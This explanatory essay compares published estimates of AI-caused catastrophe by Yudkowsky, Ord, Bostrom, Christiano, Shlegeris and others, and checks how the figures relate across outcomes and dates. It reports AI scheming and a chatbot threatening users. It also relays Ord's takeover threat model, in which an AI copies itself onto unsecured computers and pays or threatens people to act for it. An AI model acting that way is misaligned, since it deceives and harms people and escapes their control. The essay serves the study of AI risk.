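| 99.99% | Rohin Shah, 2022 | Second-hand reports |
| About 95% | A commenter replying to Shah | A guess that corrects the 99.99% |
| 96–98% | Another commenter, 2022 | An anonymous survey answer that sounded like Yudkowsky |
| More than 90% | Scott Alexander, 2023 | What Yudkowsky "seems to think" |
| About 100% | AI Impacts | *AGI Ruin* |
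| 99.999% | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | A remark in a video |

In the 2017 bet, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200 if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of doom is 50%, because he keeps the $100 either way and owes $200 only if the world survives. Cotra had misread the odds as two to one.

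Interest makes even the 50% figure doubtful. At a return of 5.5% a year after inflation, $100 doubles in thirteen years, so a person could accept the same terms without expecting a catastrophe at all. Yudkowsky said he thought of the bet while joking, and warned that it didn't necessarily reflect a firm view.

The 40% figure has similar problems. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, Yudkowsky bought shares that pay out if AI wipes out humanity by 2030, at prices of up to 40%. Nobody would be alive to collect the winnings, so buyers must have another reason, such as making a point or hoping to resell the shares at a higher price.

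Yudkowsky may really have said 99.99%, but about a narrower question. The commenter who guessed 95% explained that Yudkowsky uses such figures for the chance of doom "without miracles", meaning on the assumption that none of his claims is too pessimistic. If he thinks this assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that humanity would survive in that case, then 99.99% on the narrower question implies an overall probability of doom just under 95%. Shah allowed for this possibility, and Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's overall figure was less extreme than 99.99%.

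Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that some people state what their own model of the world implies, while others first adjust for disagreement from other intelligent people. If Yudkowsky does the first and his colleagues do the second, he will sound more confident than they do even if their models are similar.

The survey figure is the weakest because only five respondents identified themselves as MIRI researchers, and the commenter picked out one of them by writing style. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site denies Hinton's 99.999% figure and calls five nines "an insane degree of confidence".

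Yudkowsky clearly thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The evidence doesn't support a more exact figure, or treating any of these numbers as his unconditional probability of extinction.

### Soares's 77%

In 2021, Soares estimated a 77% chance that AI systems able to plan and act strategically would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He was reviewing a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and he used Carlsmith's method of multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumed that the earlier steps had happened. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5%.

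The 77% already accounts for the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, so Soares must have given every step at least 77%. Carlsmith gave two of the steps only 40%, and put the chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070 at 65%. Soares was therefore more confident than Carlsmith both that powerful AI would come by 2070 and that it would go badly.

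The 2025 book's title is a claim about what happens if superintelligence is built, so the difference between Soares's overall probability of 77% in 2021 and the book's near-certainty doesn't show that he became more pessimistic. If he thought in 2021 that superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving by 2070, and that its arrival was 96% likely to end in catastrophe, his overall probability would have been about 77%, and he could already have held the view in the title. The outcomes also differ, because the book predicts that everyone will die, whereas Carlsmith's final steps concern humanity permanently losing power.

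AI Impacts also names Soares among the people who called their estimates provisional, and warns readers not to treat such figures as definitive. There is no published figure of his from before 2021 to compare with the 77%, so readers can't tell from it whether he had become more or less worried.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel wrote his post in 2022, after "Death with Dignity" had frightened many readers despite containing, in his view, no substantial new arguments. He thought they were reacting to who had written it. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky's arguments deserved attention, since Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, but argued that his probabilities deserved no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the probability of existential catastrophe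 from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's forecasts, which Garfinkel himself described as cherry-picked. He counted two as clear failures: the early arrival of dangerous nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky's hope that his own team would build a superhuman AI by about 2010. Others were harder to judge, including Yudkowsky's view in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement making a few deep discoveries and producing an AI that could reprogram itself and rapidly transform the world. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more. Garfinkel argued that the following years had looked more like Hanson's picture, since recent progress had depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

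Garfinkel also thought the remembered 50% counted against Yudkowsky, because even that was more than the arguments of the early 2010s could support. Those arguments relied heavily on a sudden jump in AI ability, and many researchers had since come to doubt that there would be one.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that half the examples were more than fifteen years old and that Yudkowsky had repeatedly disowned his views from that period. He compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high-school essay. Yudkowsky had also called the 2001 date for superhuman AI "only a guess". Habryka still expected AI to advance in sudden jumps and put the probability of doom above 50%. He thought it unfair to blame Yudkowsky for failing to admit errors that both of them believed he hadn't made.

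Garfinkel did not change his view on nanotechnology. He said few students decide, as Yudkowsky had, that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years trying to prevent it. He found the resemblance to Yudkowsky's present view of AI striking. Bensinger answered that acting on an unusual belief reflects better on a person than holding it and doing nothing.

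Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but proposed correcting Yudkowsky's probabilities for this and still giving serious weight to his general view of the problem. He argued that people who open up a new subject make bold claims and get some of them wrong, and that those with cleaner records have often claimed very little.

Shah, who took part in the same discussion, thought the exact probabilities mattered for some decisions. Work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases succeeds only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. A 50% chance of AI doom therefore halves the value of such work, a 95% chance reduces it to a twentieth, and a 99.99% chance reduces it to a ten-thousandth. A funder who took the second-hand 99.99% literally would have almost no reason to spend money on biosecurity.

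Another commenter brought up Soares, who came to the subject much later than Yudkowsky and reached similar conclusions. His agreement would be useful evidence if he had reached them independently, but as someone else replied, a person who disagreed with Yudkowsky would have been unlikely to become head of MIRI.

After reading the comments, Garfinkel wrote that he had given too little support for his central claim about deference, because he had shown some reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's forecasts without properly weighing them against the reasons to trust him. He said he should have explained how he chose his examples and might drop one about "coherence arguments", which are arguments from the mathematics of rational choice that advanced AI will relentlessly pursue fixed goals. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky's record suggested a "substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions".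 Habryka objected that Garfinkel's two clearest examples both came from the very start of Yudkowsky's career.

Garfinkel's narrower conclusion is reasonable. The early failures are good evidence that Yudkowsky trusted dramatic forecasts too much when he was about twenty, but weaker evidence about him two decades later. His policy on numbers makes better evidence hard to find. A critic has to know how confident someone was to check whether they were overconfident, and Garfinkel mostly had to judge Yudkowsky's confidence from his tone.

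### Did his confidence come from deep learning?

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, trains a large neural network on data instead of relying on rules written by programmers. Its rise in the 2010s happened around the same time as the change in Yudkowsky's public tone, and people disagree about whether it caused the change.

In an exchange on LessWrong, the researcher Matthew Barnett said that Yudkowsky had warned for many years that catastrophe was possible, but had made its likelihood his main argument only around the time deep learning emerged. If so, something about deep learning presumably prompted the shift, and the older arguments aren't enough on their own to justify near-certainty.

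Garrett Baker replied that Yudkowsky had made his central points long before deep learning. Baker searched Arbital, a site that hosts much of Yudkowsky's technical writing on alignment, and found two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function". Baker thought Yudkowsky could always have believed AGI would be disastrous if it came soon. The success of deep learning would then have raised Yudkowsky's overall probability of doom by making an early arrival more likely.

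Barnett answered that an earlier date for AGI isn't enough to justify a higher probability of catastrophe, because anyone who had always expected AGI to arrive eventually should already have included the danger in their estimate. This is right for a probability with no time limit, though an early arrival can still increase the danger by leaving less time to solve alignment.

A third commenter offered an explanation that fits parts of both accounts. Yudkowsky and Soares had long believed that a good outcome would require a detailed theory of how to express human values in a form that a machine could pursue. Deep learning lets companies build very capable systems without such a theory. On this account, the basic worry is old, and deep learning made them more pessimistic because it looked like a way to reach superintelligence without solving that problem. Critics are frustrated that Yudkowsky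 hasn't explained more fully how his views on deep learning changed, and they point out that networks trained on human writing may also absorb human values.

The 2011 argument with Egan supports Barnett's description of the public case. Yudkowsky was then arguing that AI risk was large enough to deserve work, and a 10% chance was enough to make that point. The remembered 50% suggests that he privately thought doom much more likely than his argument required, before deep learning had most of its successes. But that figure is only a memory, and even if it is accurate, he moved from an even chance to near certainty during the decade in which deep learning took over the field. "Death with Dignity" suggests another reason for the change, since Yudkowsky complained there about how little effort humanity was making to solve the problem.

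## What have Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom said over time?

Toby Ord published numerical probabilities of catastrophe, which Yudkowsky had long refused to do. A table in his 2020 book *The Precipice* lists his estimates of the chance that each danger he had studied would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Unaligned AI had the highest, at about 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics had 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and all causes together 1 in 6. Nick Bostrom had been writing about these dangers for longer than Ord but has hardly ever given probabilities for them.

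### How Ord got to 1 in 10

Ord gave the same total before the book came out. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)* (2018), he said there was "something like a one in six chance" that humanity wouldn't make it through the century. He called AI probably the biggest risk, and said the risk from biotechnology was a half or a quarter as large. Even if those two risks made up the whole 1 in 6, AI's share can't have been much above 14%, and it was lower if he left room for other causes. The book's figures are consistent with this, since its 1 in 30 for biotechnology is a third of its 1 in 10 for AI. Ord's view seems to have stayed about the same while he finished writing.

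Ord warned readers of *The Precipice* not to treat his numbers as precise, because he meant them to show "the right order of magnitude". He included them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and only call them "serious", which could mean one in a million or something far larger. He didn't expect his arguments to compel anyone else to accept the same figures.

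Ord split the AI figure into two steps in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview about the book for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gave humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of losing control. Multiplying 50% by 20% gives 10%.

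Ord supported the 50% with surveys in which AI experts and the general public both put the chance of smarter-than-human AI this century at about one half. He cited no survey for the 20%. He reasoned that the people trying to align AI find it extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful, so it was hard to give humanity better than an 80% chance. But these researchers are not a neutral group, and Ord himself had said in 2018 that they gave higher estimates of the risk than anyone else.

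Elsewhere in the interview he suggested that a reasonable person might start with anything between a 5% and a 95% chance that humans lose control once such AI exists. Combined with a 50% chance that such AI arrives, that gives an overall risk of 2.5% to 47.5%.

Ord told his interviewers, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." His reason was that an AI that took control might keep people alive as the most interesting thing within its reach. Humanity would still have lost its potential, and Ord defines that loss as an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone dies. His 10% is therefore a probability of existential catastrophe, and listing it as a chance of extinction misstates it.

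Ord also assumed, in making this estimate, that people would respond to the danger. For all risks together, he put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 3 if the world went on mostly ignoring them, then halved it because he expected near misses and clearer evidence to prompt people to act. He didn't say how much of the reduction applied to AI, so nobody can work out his business-as-usual figure for AI alone. When governments began to take AI risk seriously in 2023, they were partly doing what Ord had already counted on, so he had less reason to lower his number than someone who had expected them to do nothing.

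### Fodor's 1 in 2,000

By May 2020 James Fodor had published a long criticism of Ord's book that put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, 1/200 of Ord's figure. Ord had argued that humanity is living through a uniquely dangerous period. That claim depends heavily on AI and engineered pandemics, and Fodor thought both were much less dangerous than Ord said. He also thought the exact probabilities mattered, partly because people have been predicting the end of the world for so long.

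A sceptic who puts the overall risk at 0.05% must disagree with Ord mostly about what happens once smarter-than-human AI exists, including whether it would want power over people and whether it could get it. If they accept his 50% chance that such AI arrives this century, they have to cut his 20% chance of losing control of it to 0.1%. Keeping the 20% would mean a 0.25% chance of arrival, when the experts in Ord's surveys said about half. A sceptic can lower both numbers, but doubt about arrival can't plausibly account for much of the gap.

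Ord had tried to make that last part believable. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he pointed out that Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and gained control of a significant fraction of the world's military power, mostly by manipulating other people. He argued that an AI could copy itself onto millions of unsecured computers, then pay, threaten or persuade people to act for it. It might build a criminal underworld as powerful as a state. A sceptic can reply that many ambitious people failed for every dictator who succeeded, and that governments would be looking for an AI that tried.

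Ord had also already responded to the idea that such a strange claim should start with a tiny probability. He thought this habit might help science as an institution guard against false alarms, but that it was a poor guide to what one person should believe. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, objected that if uncertainty is a reason to worry, people should worry most about whatever they know least about. Ord agreed that there also has to be some positive reason for concern. For AI, he argued by analogy that humans control the future of gorillas because of human intellectual abilities, so creating something with greater abilities could put humans in the gorillas' position. The dispute depends more on the strength of this analogy than on any survey of arrival dates.

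Ord said that 2% was not all that different from his 10%, since it would take little evidence to move someone between them and both would justify similar action. In the book he said much the same about 1%. The table applies the rule for updating odds to these figures, and its last column shows how many times more likely that evidence would have to be if no catastrophe is coming than if one is.

| Estimate | Odds of catastrophe | Evidence needed to get there from 10% |
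|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | About 5 times |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 11 times |
| 0.05% (Fodor) | 1 to 1,999 | About 220 times |

Fodor's estimate is thus well outside the range that Ord was willing to treat as near agreement.

### What Ord has said since 2020

After the book came out, the question people asked Ord most was how the risks had changed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far". He said instead that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed, with no clear direction overall.

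How far his estimate could have moved without changing the published figure depends on how he rounds. If he rounds to the nearest power of ten, anything from about 3% to 32% counts as 10%, so his estimate could have tripled. But he had used 1 in 30 for pandemics, which suggests a finer scale, on which 10% covers roughly 6% to 17%. He also said that nuclear risk had risen, without replacing his estimate of 1 in 1,000. If he had thought AI risk was clearly higher or lower, he could have said so in the same way.

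The most encouraging change was in the type of AI being developed. When Ord wrote the book, the leading work towards AGI used game-playing agents, which learned to beat any opponent but had no information about human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which aren't agents unless someone builds them into agents. The standard argument for catastrophe, which Ord had relied on in the book, therefore no longer applied directly. Language models are also trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, though the problem of making them care about it remains. In 2020 Ord had said he would be a lot less worried about AI that wasn't like an agent, provided nobody could or would turn it into one. That condition already looked doubtful in 2024, because he expected people to turn language models into agents.

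Competition had worsened. In 2023 Microsoft challenged Google's search business with a chatbot that threatened some of its users, and Google merged its two AI laboratories and focused on putting language models into products. Ord feared that companies this large would push researchers into riskier releases and make it harder to stop in an emergency. But he welcomed the sudden interest from governments, including new safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

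Ord also used climate change to explain that a risk estimate can fall for two reasons. Countries had cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the danger itself. Scientists had also narrowed down how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon, which showed that the worst cases had always been less likely than people feared. Estimates of AI risk can change for the same two reasons. Corporate racing and regulation change the danger, while the success of language models is partly a discovery about how advanced AI can be built. Even if Ord had published a new percentage, it wouldn't have shown how much of the change came from each reason.

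Some of the encouraging news has since become less reassuring. According to a summary of the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that language models had begun to pursue goals and even scheme, because companies now also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success. He also discussed AI-assisted bioweapons and people using AI to seize power, which his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI does not cover. The summary gives no probability.

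In July 2026, Ord gave several numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, but they were about when powerful AI will arrive, not the probability of catastrophe. His median date for "transformative AI" was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. He gave it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026) reports that his 80% confidence interval runs from roughly three years to more than a hundred.

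Ord came to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2020 he gave a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would arrive within a century, and in 2026 he gave the same chance that something similarly powerful would arrive within twelve years. If he still gave humanity an 80% chance of keeping control afterwards, the earlier dates alone would raise his probability of an AI catastrophe this century above 10%.

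But he may no longer give it 80%. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalled that much of the danger in Yudkowsky's original story came from a program rewriting its own code with nobody involved, so its makers had to get everything right before they started it. AI companies now improve their systems more gradually, with thousands of researchers, and can read much of a model's reasoning because it is in English. Ord thought this looked somewhat safer than Yudkowsky's story and that a runaway intelligence explosion was unlikely.

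He still took the possibility seriously. He thought a misaligned model might pass its aims on to the successor it helps design, and that progress might go so fast that society misses the smaller accidents it would normally learn from. He wanted a moratorium on superintelligence, but that alone is weak evidence of his probability, because he thought even a small risk would justify far more effort than people were making.

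To make that point, he said that if there is "say a 1-in-100 risk" of extinction, that amounts to 80 million deaths on average, more than in the Second World War. He was supposing a low risk for the sake of argument. Quoting 1 in 100 as his new estimate would wrongly suggest that he had become much more optimistic since 2020.

Ord did not replace his 10% estimate in either the 2024 talk or the 2026 interview. In early 2024 he thought the risk was still roughly what it had been, and by 2026 he expected powerful AI much sooner than he once had. It is unclear whether he now thinks a catastrophe is more likely, because he has also found reasons to think its arrival could be less dangerous than he feared.

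### Bostrom's 25%

Bostrom published his best-known estimate eighteen years before Ord published his. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, it "would be misguided" to set the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers every cause and has no time frame.

Bostrom's estimate has no end date, so it is hard to say whether he was more pessimistic than Ord. Someone who accepts Ord's 1 in 6 chance for this century and expects the same for the next would put the chance of catastrophe over both centuries at about 31%, which is consistent with both men's estimates.

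The 2002 paper gives a better clue to Bostrom's view of AI in its list of ways intelligent life might suddenly end. He ranked them roughly by how likely he thought they were, although he said the order was mainly a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. He listed flawed superintelligence again among the disasters that would leave humanity with a very poor future. His overall estimate was only a minimum, and it is unknown how much of it came from AI.

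In 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical" among people who had examined the question. These were other people's estimates for a fixed period, and he added that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. The range therefore doesn't show a reduction from 25%.

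### From *Superintelligence* to 2026

By 2014 Bostrom had written a book about AI, the fourth item on his old list. He clearly thought AI deserved more attention than before, but that could have been because almost nobody was working on the danger, rather than because he thought disaster had become more likely.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives no probability of his own for an AI catastrophe. In a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", he argues that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. A default outcome is what happens if nobody does enough to prevent it, so even an exact probability of catastrophe by default wouldn't have been his overall forecast. He says in the preface that he chose words such as "possibly" and "very likely" with care, and those words are the closest the book comes to giving his probability of catastrophe.

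Bostrom was more specific about dates. In the book, he reports results from his survey with Vincent Müller, in which the typical expert gave only about a 10% chance that human-level AI would still not exist by 2075. Bostrom thought 10% was too low, even for 2100. These percentages are about when human-level AI will arrive, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom's next book on the subject, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about what people would do with their lives if superintelligence solved their practical problems. He assumed success there, so he didn't need to say how likely it was.

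Bostrom returned to the danger in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper about when people alive today should want superintelligence built. Ord had compared humanity's position to Russian roulette. Bostrom thought that was the wrong comparison for building superintelligence. He likened it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will eventually die and a superintelligence might find a way to stop ageing.

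The simplest version of his argument assumes that people have about 40 years left on average if nobody builds superintelligence, and about 1,400 if somebody builds it and all goes well. The larger figure is roughly how long people would live if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy young adult. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *p* is below about 97%.

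That 97% is a break-even point, and Bostrom was not predicting any particular chance of doom. The figure depends entirely on the assumed lifespans. If a successful superintelligence gave people only 400 years, it would fall to 90%, although AI would be just as dangerous.

Bostrom then considered waiting while safety research lowers the risk, using a wide range of starting risks and rates of progress. For many of these values, the best course was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. People can use the calculation whether they give AI a 5% or an 80% chance of killing everyone, and Bostrom can show what follows from a value without believing it.

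The paper is less cautious than Bostrom's earlier work, but a change in whose interests he counted is enough to explain the difference, even if his probability of catastrophe has stayed the same throughout. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of millions of years. He was counting everyone who might ever live, whereas in 2026 he deliberately counted only people who are alive now. Many of them would die during a long delay, while future generations would lose little from a delay and everything from extinction.

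## Do the numbers describe the same outcome?

Bostrom changed whose interests he counted. Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong, Buck Shlegeris and Katja Grace have instead changed the outcome they were estimating, so large rises and falls in their percentages may not mean that they changed their minds.

### When one outcome contains another

Extinction by AI is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than existential catastrophe from AI overall. AI takeover overlaps with both but isn't a subset of either. Machines could take control and leave people alive, or people could die out in a war fought with weapons that AI designed but didn't control. A takeover might not be an existential catastrophe if the machines governed well enough for humanity to keep most of its potential.

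Readers can sometimes compare numbers for different outcomes if one outcome includes the other. Suppose a writer gives extinction 30%, and a few years later gives existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, 20%. Their later probability of extinction can be at most 20%, so it has fallen by at least ten points. Their earlier probability of existential catastrophe must have been at least 30%, so that has fallen too. Likewise, a writer must have become more worried if their later number for the narrower outcome is higher than their earlier number for the broader one.

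When one outcome includes another, a writer's estimates for the two show a change of view only if the narrower outcome has the higher probability. A writer who first gives extinction 10% and later gives existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, 30% may have believed both numbers all along. The rule also works only if both estimates assume the same condition and cover the same period. It doesn't work for outcomes that only partly overlap, unless the writer says by how much.

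### Christiano's 10%

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano said that AI alignment was "like 10% doominess". When Ronny Fernandez, one of the interviewers, asked what that meant, Christiano explained that failure to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation.

This figure is an average loss, not the probability of an event. It is the chance of each possible failure multiplied by the share of the future's value that failure would destroy, added up across all the failures. A 10% chance of losing everything gives an expected loss of 10%, but so does a 20% chance of losing half or a 40% chance of losing a quarter. One of Christiano's several reasons for hope was that unaligned AI is "probably not that bad", so he thought severity made some difference.

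He also used his narrow definition of alignment, so he left out misuse, war and most other concerns about AI.

He used the same measure in December 2021, on a podcast about AI safety research. He told the host, Daniel Filan (2021), that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. When Filan asked, Christiano said this figure didn't assume that the failure would happen. If people failed at alignment as badly as possible, he expected the future to lose close to 100% of its value.

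These two statements are comparable because both are about the expected loss from failing to align AI, both account for the chance that nothing goes wrong, and neither has a time limit. Christiano's estimate went from 10% to between 10% and 20%, which is hardly a change by his own standards, since he had said in 2019 that his answers varied from day to day by more than his views did.

### Christiano's 22%, 20% and 46%

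In 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for different outcomes, because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete. Public lists also attribute a figure of 50% to him.

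The three events overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some futures two or three times. Christiano gave enough detail to separate them.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die within the ten years | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans don't die within the ten years | 11% |
| AI doesn't take over, but most humans die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
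| Neither happens, but humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The two takeover rows add up to his 22%, the two rows in which most humans die add up to his 20%, and the first four rows add up to his 46%. A reader who knew only the 22% and the 20% could put the chance of a takeover, mass death or both anywhere from 22% to 42%, but the breakdown shows that it was 31%. The takeover figure has no time limit, but Christiano told a commenter that nearly all of it fell within the ten years.

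AI takeover accounts for less than half of the 46%. The 15% in the fourth row covers people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments while AI speeds up technological change. Quoting 46% as his probability of AI takeover would more than double his estimate.

The 20% isn't a probability of extinction either. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, and humanity might recover from losing 60% of its people. The 20% is still an upper limit on his probability of extinction, because extinction would also count as most humans dying. He counted the 9% in the third row as extinction to reach 46%, and later admitted that this was imprecise.

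Secondary sources have added mistakes. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an introductory web page, gives Christiano's 46% as 55%, which doesn't match the sum of the estimates that make it up. Its main text also presents his 20% as a probability of extinction, although a footnote describes the figure correctly.

Christiano's 10% from 2019 and his 46% from 2023 describe different outcomes, so comparing them doesn't show that his fear more than quadrupled. The 46% includes wars and dystopias that he deliberately left out in 2019. The 20% covers deaths from any cause, whatever happens to the survivors' future, and the 22% is about who ends up in control. None of these three numbers measures how much of the future's value would be lost, as the 2019 number did.

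Christiano's 2019 number is most comparable to one part of his takeover figure, the 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over. He gave another 7% to a later takeover by the AI systems that those systems build. If a takeover by human-built AI destroys two thirds of the future's value on average, the 15% chance implies an expected loss of 10%, the same as his 2019 figure. If it destroys everything, the expected loss is 15%, in the middle of his 2021 range. Christiano said only that takeover was pretty bad in expectation and might not be an objectively terrible future, which is too vague for anyone else to convert his probability into an expected loss.

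If the expected loss is 10% of the future's value, the chance of losing at least half of that value can be at most 20%, because a 20% chance of losing half is already an expected loss of 10%. The 22% chance of takeover is slightly above that limit, but it would show a rise in Christiano's estimate only if he thought every takeover would destroy at least half of the future's value, and he didn't.

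### Christiano in 2026

Christiano's latest numbers are for an outcome close to takeover. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

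He kept loss of control separate from deaths, as he had in 2023. He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment. He wrote that "most people could die" in that case, but gave no percentage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), about the public's sudden discovery of researchers' odds, quoted both remarks and described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe.

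People could lose control of AI without any AI system gaining control of them, but an irreversible loss of control is close enough to Christiano's idea of takeover for a rough comparison. If the two are treated as the same, his 15% over three years means his total probability of takeover is now at least 15%. That doesn't prove a rise from the 22% he gave in 2023. But if his total were still 22%, only seven percentage points would be left for all the years after 2029. That seems low for someone who wrote in the same statement that full automation of AI research might be several years away. His total has probably risen, although he hasn't published a new one.

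His new position may also have affected how he wrote. Some commenters thought a board member would have to soften his language, but another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. If he also lowered his published numbers, his real estimates are higher.

### Armstrong, Shlegeris and Grace

The other three writers' series are shorter. Most of the wording in the table comes from the lists by Aird and AI Impacts, and the last Shlegeris entry is from one of his forum comments.

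| Who and when | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2014 | 33–50% | Humanity doesn't survive AI |
| Armstrong and Pamlin, 2015 | 0–10% | "Infinite impact" from AI within 100 years |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 5–30% | AGI threatens humanity's survival or permanently curtails its potential |
| Shlegeris, 2020 | 50% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |
| Shlegeris, 2023 | 25% | AI coup |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | About 35% | AI takeover within ten years |
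| Grace, 2022 | 7% | AI destroys the world |
| Grace, 2023 | 19% | A bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour |

Armstrong's range for 2014 comes from one filmed interview. According to Aird's notes, Armstrong first gave humanity a two-in-three chance of surviving. He then changed this to 50% for an AI that was "actually superintelligent" and 60% for AI in general, and said the number "fluctuates a lot". Aird couldn't tell whether Armstrong meant extinction or existential catastrophe.

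The "infinite impact" in the 2015 report covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. It is still narrower than existential catastrophe, because it leaves out a takeover in which people and civilisation survive under machine rule. If Armstrong was talking about extinction in 2014, the drop to at most 10% looks real, because the later figure covers a broader outcome. But he gave the range jointly with Dennis Pamlin, and it covers only a century, so it is poor evidence of what he himself believed.

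The 2020 range is Armstrong's own estimate for what is essentially existential catastrophe. Its upper end is 30%, just below the lowest figure he gave in 2014. If he assumed the same things about whether AI arrives both times, his estimate fell whether he meant extinction or existential catastrophe in 2014, because existential catastrophe includes extinction.

Armstrong may have become more optimistic, but his published estimates don't establish it. The 50% in 2014 was for an AI that was already superintelligent. Someone who thinks such an AI has a 60% chance of being built, and a 50% chance of ending humanity if it is, has an overall probability of 30%, which is inside the 2020 range. The gap between 30% and 33% is also small for a number that fluctuates a lot. Both estimates date from before 2021, so they can't show how he responded to later AI systems. The 2020 range is his most recent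 figure in AI Impacts' list, which stops in December 2023.

Shlegeris's 50% comes from a podcast about alignment research, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (Perry, 2020). Its list of topics includes the "probability of AI-induced existential risk". Because that phrase literally means the probability of a risk, Aird assumed that Shlegeris meant the probability of an existential catastrophe.

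A coup is a takeover, which most people in this debate would count as one kind of existential catastrophe. So the 25% from 2023 is only a minimum for the probability Shlegeris gave to existential catastrophe that year. He could have believed in both years that AI had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that half of those catastrophes would be coups, so the apparent halving doesn't show that he changed his mind.

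There is better evidence that Shlegeris had lowered his estimate in his note introducing the talk from which AI Impacts took the 25%. He wrote that his estimate of existential risk from AI "used to be way higher". He was explaining why a 10–20% chance of takeover had come to feel low to him, and said he regretted sounding so relaxed about it. That 10–20% is a different quantity again, the chance of takeover if companies deploy transformative AI within ten years and follow the plan he had described in the talk. He was looking back only a few years, and the published 50% supports his memory.

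In 2026 someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Shlegeris for his unconditional probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He instead gave a probability of about 35% for AI takeover in that period. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that after a takeover about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that the chance of literal extinction was about 25%.

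Multiplying 35% by 25% gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover in the next decade that leads to extinction. The chance of extinction within the decade itself is lower, because Greenblatt was counting any extinction within 300 years of the takeover and thought that full extinction might take considerably longer than most of the deaths. Quoting the 35% as Shlegeris's probability of extinction within ten years therefore overstates it about fourfold or more.

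The 25% and the 35% are easier to compare, since a coup and a takeover are much the same thing. A 35% chance of takeover within ten years means at least a 35% chance of it ever happening. If the 25% was an overall probability with no conditions, Shlegeris's estimate of takeover rose by at least ten percentage points between 2023 and 2026. The 35% is still compatible with the 50% given in 2020 for existential catastrophe, because that estimate included other disasters and had no time limit.

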